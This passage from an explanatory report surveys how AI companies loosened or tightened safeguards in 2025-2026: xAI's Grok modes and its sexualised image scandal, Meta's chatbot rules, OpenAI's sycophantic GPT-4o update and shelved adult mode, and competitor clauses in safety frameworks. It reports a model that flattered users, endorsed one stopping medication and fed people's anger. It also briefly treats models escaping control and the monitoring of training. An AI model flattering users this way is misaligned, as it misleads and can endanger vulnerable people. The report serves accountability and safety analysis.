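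The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that xAI rolled back its limits on sexual material as part of a push to get people to use Grok for longer, and that Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting. The push seems to have attracted users. Gruber (2026) quotes a report in which two recent xAI employees estimated that pornography, adult role-play and similar uses made up well over half of Grok's traffic. But high traffic doesn't guarantee profit. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* reports that SpaceX, by then xAI's parent company, warned investors as it prepared to sell shares in 2026 that the Spicy and Unhinged modes might bring lawsuits, enforcement and a backlash from advertisers. Regulators had already acted against Grok by then, yet Musk had said in March that "if it's allowed in an R-rated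 movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine".

Meta also relaxed its rules, but it didn't tell the public. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable behaviour for Meta's chatbots. It permitted them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also allowed them to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to write a false story about a living person if they added a disclaimer. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages about children an error and removed them. It did not change other passages that Reuters had asked about.

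Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly pressed for looser chatbots, telling employees, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this", according to TechSpot's summary of an April 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation. Fortune (2025) reports that, as part of this loosening, Meta exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. In a letter to Meta that August, Senator Schatz's office (2025) cited reports that the company's leaders were impatient with managers who moved "too cautiously" and with safety measures that made chatbots "boring". Yann LeCun had made the same complaint about BlenderBot.

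Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes court documents from New Mexico's child safety lawsuit against Meta. According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and an emphasis on choice and "non-censorship". Employees later wrote that he had rejected parental controls. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, warned of an "inevitable societal backlash". But the same documents show that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and none of the messages came from him directly. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively.

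The backlash Clegg predicted did make Meta stricter. In January 2026, days before the trial was due to start, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide (Oreskovic, 2026, *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters*). Character.AI, which was facing lawsuits from parents, had already barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025.

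### Trained to please

OpenAI made ChatGPT riskier without anyone deciding to accept more risk. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had. Within days, people were posting conversations in which ChatGPT praised absurd business plans and congratulated a user for stopping their medication. Telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them is called sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and published two explanations.

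Developers train chatbots partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like flattery, and the new score weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9 (the numbers are made up). If quality counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins 7.4 to 6.6. If each counts for half, the flattering answer wins 7.5 to 6.5. Developers can therefore train a flattering model without intending to, by giving approval a little too much weight.

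OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it trusted the positive results over the testers. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release. Besides flattering people, the model had encouraged their anger and validated their doubts, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

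Correcting the problem had a commercial downside. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, flattered users less, and many of them demanded GPT-4o back. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. According to a New York Times investigation, ChatGPT head Nick Turley told staff in October that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

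### Erotica for verified adults

On October 14, 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon become more permissive. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*, he wrote that OpenAI had made it "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and that "erotica for verified adults" would follow in December. PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025) quotes him as saying that ChatGPT would also act like a friend if a user wanted that, but not "because we are usage-maxxing". Turley's goal for daily users makes this denial hard to accept at face value.

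Two months earlier Altman had said he was proud that OpenAI hadn't added a "sex bot avatar" to boost growth (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). xAI had just released Ani at the time. OpenAI had written in its first Model Spec, in May 2024, that it was exploring sexual content for adults, so competition from Grok more likely affected the timing than the idea. The investor Mark Cuban objected that parents wouldn't trust the age checks and would move their children to other chatbots. Altman replied to his critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the policy with age limits for films.

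Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, publicly refused to follow it into sexual chatbots. "That's just not a service we're going to provide," said Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, on October 23. He called the turn towards such chatbots "very dangerous" and added that "other companies will build that" (Rogelberg, 2025, *After Microsoft invested $13 billion into OpenAI, its AI chief is slamming*). The refusal was a fairly weak signal, because Microsoft sells mainly to businesses and probably gave up little revenue. But it does show that a large company saw an advantage in being stricter.

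OpenAI never launched the adult mode. It missed its December launch date, then postponed the feature again to work on what it called higher priorities for more users, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. On March 26, 2026, it put the project on hold indefinitely. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company first wanted long-term research on sexual conversations and emotional attachment.

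The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarises several other reasons that the Financial Times found. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Advisers feared unhealthy attachments when plaintiffs in at least eight lawsuits were already blaming ChatGPT for users' deaths. OpenAI's system for estimating age was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for minors, the system would have treated one in ten of them as adults. Investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

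OpenAI was now in the position Google had been in before ChatGPT, with more to lose from a scandal than the small firms that already sold erotic chatbots. In August 2026 it instead began placing every user it identified as under 18 in a version of ChatGPT without romantic language, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that the adult mode still had no launch date in September.

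### Sora and other people's faces

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social media app, on September 30, 2025, five days after Meta released Vibes, a feed of AI videos. Jamaica Gleaner's *OpenAI shutting down Sora* (2026) describes the app as an attempt to win attention and perhaps advertising from TikTok, YouTube and Meta.

OpenAI's rules for living people were stricter than Grok's. Users could put a real person in a video only if that person had recorded their face and voice and given permission, which the person could later withdraw. But the rule didn't cover the dead, and users soon made degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr. OpenAI blocked his likeness in October at his estate's request. It had also let users generate copyrighted characters unless the owners objected, but within days of the launch it promised owners more control. In both cases, OpenAI added the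 protection after release, when someone with influence complained.

The Sora app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January its downloads had fallen by 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the alarm the app had raised in Hollywood. OpenAI attributed the closure to growing demand for computing power and a new focus on robotics, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). A planned $1 billion investment from Disney, which had agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora, also fell through. The adult mode is stronger evidence that backlash made OpenAI more careful, because falling use and high costs might have been enough to close Sora.

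### Less testing and missing system cards

Companies also took more risk in ways that customers couldn't see. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that the company had given some testers less than a week with o3. GPT-4's testers had six months. Swan, in *Safety Versus Profits*, quotes one tester who thought demand for the model was driving the hurry and said, "This is a recipe for disaster." METR had three weeks with o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, and warned that a more thorough evaluation would probably reveal more abilities or risks.

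The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat exaggerates the decline, since OpenAI had automated many of its tests by 2025 and could run them much faster. But automation helps only with dangers that the company already knows to test for. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Testers also often worked on an earlier version of a model than the one OpenAI released, though OpenAI called the versions "basically identical". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, doubted that the company was keeping its promise to train special versions of its best models to see how much they could help with tasks such as making biological weapons.

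System cards also came late or not at all.

| Model | Released in 2025 | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 17 | None by late June |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25 | Three weeks later |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 5 | Published, but vague about safety |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14 | No system card |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9 | Six weeks later |

OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card because it wasn't at the frontier, and Google described the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental. Both explanations let a company decide when its own promises apply. Google's is especially weak because the public could already use the model. In May, OpenAI partly made up for the missing card by publishing a web page of safety results for its models, including GPT-4.1.

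When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly called the omission reckless, and Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". xAI published a card on August 20. The criticism may have helped, but xAI also had another reason to start documenting its tests: three weeks earlier, it had signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

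## Safeguards that depend on what rivals do, 2023 to 2026

In its first safety framework, in 2023, Anthropic refused to treat a rival's dangerous model as an excuse for releasing one of its own. By October 2025 at least six companies had frameworks in which a rival's model could affect their own safeguards or risk ratings. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its general pledge to pause when its safeguards weren't ready, and promised to delay only in certain competitive situations.

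### Choosing a baseline

A company's estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline it chooses. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for the research centre GovAI, describes several options, such as comparing a model with human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. Any of these comparisons is easier than estimating absolute (total) risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them.

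Suppose one company releases a model that helps novices make a biological weapon, and a second company then releases an equally capable one. Both models add a large risk compared with the tools available in 2021, but the second seems to add almost none compared with the first. A company that invokes a competitor clause uses the comparison with the first model to justify weaker safeguards.

Other industries also measure marginal risk, but rarely in this way. A principle in European transport regulation requires new systems to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so the comparison sets a minimum standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The closest parallel they found is in virus research, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several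 already work with the same virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, while AI companies mostly apply their clauses themselves.

### The clauses of six companies

Anthropic's 2023 exception for an "extreme emergency" required it to consult governments before it loosened its restrictions. In October 2024 the company adopted a much broader clause. It applied if another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that it would be adding only a small amount of risk, and the clause did not require it to consult a government first. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

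OpenAI's first framework had no such clause, but the company added one in April 2025, in the "Marginal risk" section of its *Preparedness Framework*. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are. These conditions are considerably stricter than Anthropic's were, particularly because OpenAI can't lower its requirements based only on a forecast about the rival.

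However, OpenAI also takes rivals into account in its ordinary release decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" each time it reviews a model's safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI must announce a change only when it makes the formal adjustment. A rival's carelessness could therefore make OpenAI's advisers more willing to approve a release without OpenAI having to tell the public.

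Outsiders would also find it difficult to notice if OpenAI lowered its requirements. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices, found the new version better structured. But he objected that OpenAI generally hadn't specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Google DeepMind added its clause in February 2025, writing that its adoption of some protocols "may depend on" whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept a narrower version, under which it may lower the security it recommends for a model's weights if the model's abilities aren't meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. According to Williams and colleagues, DeepMind also still describes some safeguards as having much less social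 value unless the whole industry applies them.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon take rivals into account earlier, when they decide how dangerous a model is. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". On a literal reading, a rival's equally dangerous model could keep Meta's model below the threshold. Meta would then have no safeguard to relax, because its framework would never have required one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies this test.

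Microsoft measures how much a model adds beyond the tools already available, including open-weight models, so its baseline rises permanently once someone publishes a dangerous open-weight model. Amazon compares its models with public research and "existing tools", which may or may not include other companies' models.

| Company | Date of the text | What a rival's model can affect | Conditions in the clause |
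|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024, replaced in February 2026 | Required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Required safeguards | Public notice, no meaningful rise in overall risk, still stricter than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Recommended security for weights | None |
| Meta | February 2025 | Whether a model counts as critical | None |
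| Microsoft | February 2025 | How dangerous a model's abilities seem | None |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Possibly how dangerous a model's abilities seem | None |

Five of the six companies adopted their clauses within about six months of Anthropic's broader one. The timing doesn't show whether they copied it. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised governments a framework by February 2025, and that deadline explains the cluster of adoptions that month just as well as copying would.

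### The case for relaxing

The argument for a competitor clause is that a safeguard is justified only if it makes the world safer. If anyone who wants help with a cyberattack can get it from another model, a filter on Claude or ChatGPT may only annoy legitimate users. Companies may also fear that strict safeguards put them at a disadvantage. Williams and colleagues did not find this reason in any framework. They also point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff.

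In theory, a clause could discourage rivals from loosening. In the earlier two-company example with low liability, a company that loosened alone earned 11 instead of 10, but only 6.5 once its rival followed. If it knew the rival would follow immediately, it would do better to stay strict. The real clauses are poorly designed for this purpose. Anthropic wrote that it "might" relax and OpenAI that it "could", and OpenAI would first have to confirm what the rival had done, while the rival could keep its new customers.

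### Three judgements

Before a company relaxes a safeguard on these grounds, it has to judge whether the rival's model is as dangerous as the clause requires, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and whether total risk would stay about the same. Williams and colleagues argue that a company could easily get any of these wrong. If it had an 80% chance of being right about each, and the errors were independent, it would have only a 51% chance of being right about all three.

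Companies have trouble measuring the abilities of their own models, let alone a rival's. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger protections, so it applied them as a precaution. A company that wanted to relax its safeguards would have an incentive to assume that a rival's model had passed. It would probably have to rely on the rival's publications, which may exaggerate the model's performance or use tests that aren't comparable.

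A rival's safeguards are even harder to assess. Companies keep some of them secret for security or commercial reasons, and testing a product may not reveal what the developer did before release. Two companies may also get equally good results by different methods, such as filtering requests and training the model to refuse. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, which shows that rivals can cooperate on assessment. But a company that plans to relax its own safeguards has little reason to ask a rival to correct its assumptions about the rival's.

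Whether total risk stays the same depends on the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, it stays the same only if attackers know about the more dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Attackers may not know about the model, and downloading and running an open-weight model takes more skill than opening ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely. One model might be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the code.

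The number of accidents grows with use, so a second carelessly made product adds more accidents even if it is no worse than the first. The risk of losing control of a model can also add up. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. Escaped models might also make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code.

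The accident argument applies less to the existing clauses than the brief suggests, because OpenAI's framework covers only severe harms. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main categories in 2025 because it didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Bad health advice and unhealthy attachment to chatbots also largely fall outside the framework, so OpenAI can relax safeguards against them without using the clause. The doubts about attackers and loss of control are more relevant to the harms the frameworks cover.

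Courts may also reject the reasoning behind these clauses. Williams and colleagues compare AI companies to the owners of five asbestos mines where the same person worked. If exposure at any two mines is enough to cause cancer, each owner can argue that precautions at their mine alone wouldn't have saved the worker. Some courts would still hold every owner liable. A company that had adopted a safeguard and later weakened it would also struggle to claim that the danger was unforeseeable. The EU's code of practice for AI developers seems to allow companies to compare their security with that of open-weight models, but it is unclear whether they may do the same for other safeguards.

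### Two illustrations

The numbers in both illustrations are made up. The first shows how small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose the industry accepts a new model if it adds no more than 5% to the existing level of risk, and each accepted model becomes part of the baseline for the next. After ten releases that each use the full allowance, risk is about 63% above its original level (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). After 15, it has more than doubled. Six companies that each released two or three models a year could reach 15 releases within about a year.

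Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, because each decision looks reasonable and nobody notices the total added risk. A fixed baseline would prevent it. If every company measured against the level of risk before the first release, and counted the models already on the market, ten releases together could add only 5%. OpenAI's condition that it must stay stricter than its rival helps less, because it stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company but lets its standards fall almost to the rival's level, and fall again if the rival loosens further.

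The second illustration is about the number of users. A careful company has 100 million users and causes one harm per million, while its rival has 10 million and causes three per million. The careful company then loosens its safeguards in response to the rival.

| | Harms per million users | Users | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 3 | 10 million | 30 |
| Company before loosening | 1 | 100 million | 100 |
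| Company after loosening | 2.5 | 100 million | 250 |

Total harms rise from 130 to 280, although the company is still safer than its rival. The company would meet OpenAI's condition about staying more protective but clearly fail the one about overall risk. To keep the increase in total harms below 5%, it could let its own rate rise only from 1 to 1.065 harms per million.

If the company stays strict, some of its users might move to the rival, and each million who switch would add two harms. But 75 million of its 100 million users would have to leave before staying strict did as much damage as loosening this much. Even if loosening won over all the rival's users, total harms would still be 275. A competitor clause therefore makes much more sense for a small company that follows a large one than for a company as popular as OpenAI.

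### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was still in force in 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The competitor clause was an exception to this commitment.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole document with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the introduction, it described the change as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would "set the pace". The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that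 this situation hadn't yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two are similar for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, including filters that block dangerous requests. The two differ more for models that could help expert teams make new weapons worse than any past pandemic. Anthropic recommends that the industry secure such models to roughly level 4 on the think tank RAND's scale, a level of security that even well-resourced attackers would struggle to defeat. On its own, it promises only to extend its existing protections to more uses and to share policy recommendations with governments.

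The policy also contains three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
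| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In this version, a model was "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The "significant lead" condition applies only to models that can greatly accelerate AI research, and only while Anthropic is clearly ahead. The second commitment covers a close race, but only if all the competitors are careful. If even one competitor is close behind and careless, neither promise to delay applies. AI races seem most dangerous in this situation, which Anthropic also gave as its reason for rewriting the policy.

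The third commitment is a rare case of a company writing a race to the top into its rules. A rival that found a better safeguard could expect Anthropic to copy it. But like the safety frameworks themselves in 2023, the commitment would spread only practices that companies can adopt without giving up much.

Anthropic also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it described as "not hard commitments", and to grade its own progress. Every three to six months it would publish a Risk Report that estimates the danger from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies on a marginal risk argument while the industry's overall risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit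 Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company, must both approve the report. Other reports need approval only from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

This procedure is more demanding than the one the 2024 clause required, and it could make a decision to relax safeguards much easier for outsiders to examine. But it regulates how Anthropic justifies going ahead with a dangerous model, whereas the earlier policy by default required it to stop.

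### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by telling Time magazine that the company didn't think it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Holden Karnofsky, who had advocated for the revision inside Anthropic, defended it at greater length in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast", but argued that this phrase had never described the policy accurately. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

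Mowshowitz disagreed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he described the revision as abandoning many earlier commitments, including a promise not to go ahead when that would be dangerous, and treated it mainly as a question of trust. He also noted that Karnofsky, who now considered making specific commitments a mistake, hadn't been at Anthropic when it made them. Max Tegmark told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was just the most striking case, because it had talked so much about safety.

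Readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong argued over an earlier essay about such commitments. The essay discussed escape clauses and relied mainly on government policy to make the commitments work. But it also included a promise to delay development "if needed", and one commenter thought it would be odd if this had applied only when other developers were delaying too.

Karnofsky is right that the pledge was already conditional. Anthropic had a narrow exception from the start and a broad one from October 2024, 16 months before the revision. But the critics are right that the pledge seemed unconditional, since the opening description of the 2025 version mentioned no such condition. Anthropic probably benefited from this impression, because Amodei says many of its recruits came for its responsible practices. In Imbrie and colleagues' terms, Anthropic had tied its hands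 less tightly than it seemed to, so the pledge was a weaker signal than many people thought.

It is also uncertain whether a unilateral pause would make the world less safe. GovAI describes the collective action problem as Anthropic's main justification, which depends on how rivals would respond. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone still lowers the risk because its rivals slow down too, but all the companies in the model are equally careful. Anthropic's argument assumes that it is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and that assumption is convenient for Anthropic even if it is true.

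### Later versions at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic revised its policy four more times by July 2026. In April it added what it called a clarification, that it remained free to pause in situations the three commitments didn't cover. This change doesn't oblige the company to do anything. In version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the latest of these revisions, Anthropic states that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such situations to make its models safer. Another, more substantial revision in April gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

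In July Anthropic changed the threshold for automated AI research, which also defines a "highly capable" model. Under the change, a model wouldn't cross the threshold if overall AI progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, and that a steady trend might continue. The explanation is reasonable, but the change means that if AI tools were doing most of the research while other sources of progress ran out, Anthropic could have a clear lead and still not be required to delay under the "significant lead" commitment.

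The same version requires Anthropic to show the complete Risk Reports to at least 200 people, instead of to all staff with regular clearance, as it had previously promised. The rest of that staff receives a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons for the change. It also agreed to disclose, at a high level, when it removes material from the public version.

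OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026, to explain how it complies with California's AI law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation for managing its most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. If the risk that remains after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI won't deploy the model until it has reduced that risk. This rule has no exception for what rivals have done.

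The new document also uses a fixed baseline for one danger. OpenAI decides whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release in 2026 can't change that baseline, so the comparison avoids the gradual increase in the first illustration. Rivals could still influence the decision, because OpenAI decides how much remaining risk is acceptable.

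In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the text again before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after early evidence that its model Astra might have reached that threshold in cybersecurity. She also reports that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power it needed. A rival that skipped such monitoring would have a cost advantage, and this kind of pressure makes a competitor clause tempting.

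OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives other reasons for tightening the company's safeguards. It cites OpenAI's own accident (the Hugging Face break-in), the evidence about its model Astra, and rapid progress in its research. OpenAI became more careful at a time when its framework would have let it point to less careful rivals.

The update apparently hadn't arrived by September 1. When OpenAI confirmed that day that Astra met the Critical threshold, its *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the April 2025 framework. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally these would be safety cases, detailed arguments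 about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this.

On November 18 OpenAI described its safeguards at three stages: research, use inside the company and public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* appears to describe its practices rather than set out a new Preparedness Framework, so the 2025 competitor clause would still stand. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI trains its models without internet access and automatically halts training if its monitoring detects that a model has connected to the internet. For research, it has a mechanism that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

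## What it cost to be permissive and what it cost to refuse, early 2026

At the end of December 2025, xAI released a feature that let users of X undress strangers in photographs, which its rivals' products blocked. Two months later, Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of Defense that its rivals accepted. It wouldn't let the department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. These events give a rough idea of what each company lost by its choice and how other companies responded.

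### Eleven days of images

Grok had offered sexual images through its Spicy mode since August 2025. On December 29, xAI added a feature to X that let users alter pictures other people had posted. SpaceDaily's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) gives typical requests, such as "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes". Grok posted the results publicly, where the person pictured and all their followers could see them.

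On December 31, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok made roughly 300,000 images on X in the nine days before that post and about 4.4 million in the nine days after it (The New York Times, 2026). The new feature and Musk's publicity for it came at almost the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the increase.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the group behind the violence test of ten chatbots, estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualised. It used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 from the about 4.6 million images Grok made between December 29 and January 8. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample were sexualised, and Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* reports that the sample included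 101 sexualised images of children.

Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X, which gives the CCDH's totals of about 3 million sexualised images and 23,338 that appeared to show children. If the sample was random, the larger total has a sampling error of about 30,000 in either direction, while the smaller total is proportionally less certain, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. These ranges don't account for mistakes by the AI classifier.

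The New York Times estimated conservatively that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. This is compatible with the CCDH's figure of 65%, because the CCDH also counted men and children. AI Forensics had found four times the CCDH's share of young people in its own collection, but it counted them whether or not the image was sexual.

None of these figures counts victims. The CCDH didn't look at the original photographs or the prompts and couldn't tell who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so some of the pictures may show invented people or users who asked for pictures of themselves. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, but that number is a central estimate, not a minimum.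 The CCDH also judged how the images looked, not whether they broke the law. Even if the true figure were half that, Grok would have made more than a thousand such images a day.

xAI had done little to prevent this. Vergnolle cites internal documents which suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. X must assess the risks of its service every year under the EU's Digital Services Act, and its three reports never assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

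### How xAI tightened the tool

The first response came in early January, when Grok's own account posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). X put the responsibility on users. Its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune, 2026, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*).

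On January 9, X limited the feature to paying users. Futurism pointed out that subscribers could still undress people in images, and that Grok's separate website still made graphic images for free. The limit probably reduced the harm, because subscribers are fewer and easier to identify, but xAI was now charging for the dangerous ability on X rather than removing it.

On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The next day, 29 of the 101 images of children in the CCDH's sample were still online. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the announcement still got sexualised pictures of themselves and their colleagues from most of their prompts. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found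 explicit material still on Grok's platform.

### Regulators, courts and app stores

Governments that could block Grok acted fastest. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it within two weeks of the feature's launch and restored access some weeks later, after X promised better safeguards.

Regulators with longer procedures are still working on their cases. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation in January and can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The European Commission opened one the same month and hadn't finished by December 3. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) lists other investigations in Canada, Brazil and California. In April Musk ignored a summons from French prosecutors, who were investigating allegations that included complicity in distributing child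 sexual abuse material.

The scandal also helped to produce an EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people, which began to apply in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed it, because X already had a duty to assess and reduce the risks of its services. That doubt is reasonable, since a regulator that takes ten months over the old rule may be no quicker with the new one. But the ban also covers small "nudify" apps, which fall outside the rules for very large platforms.

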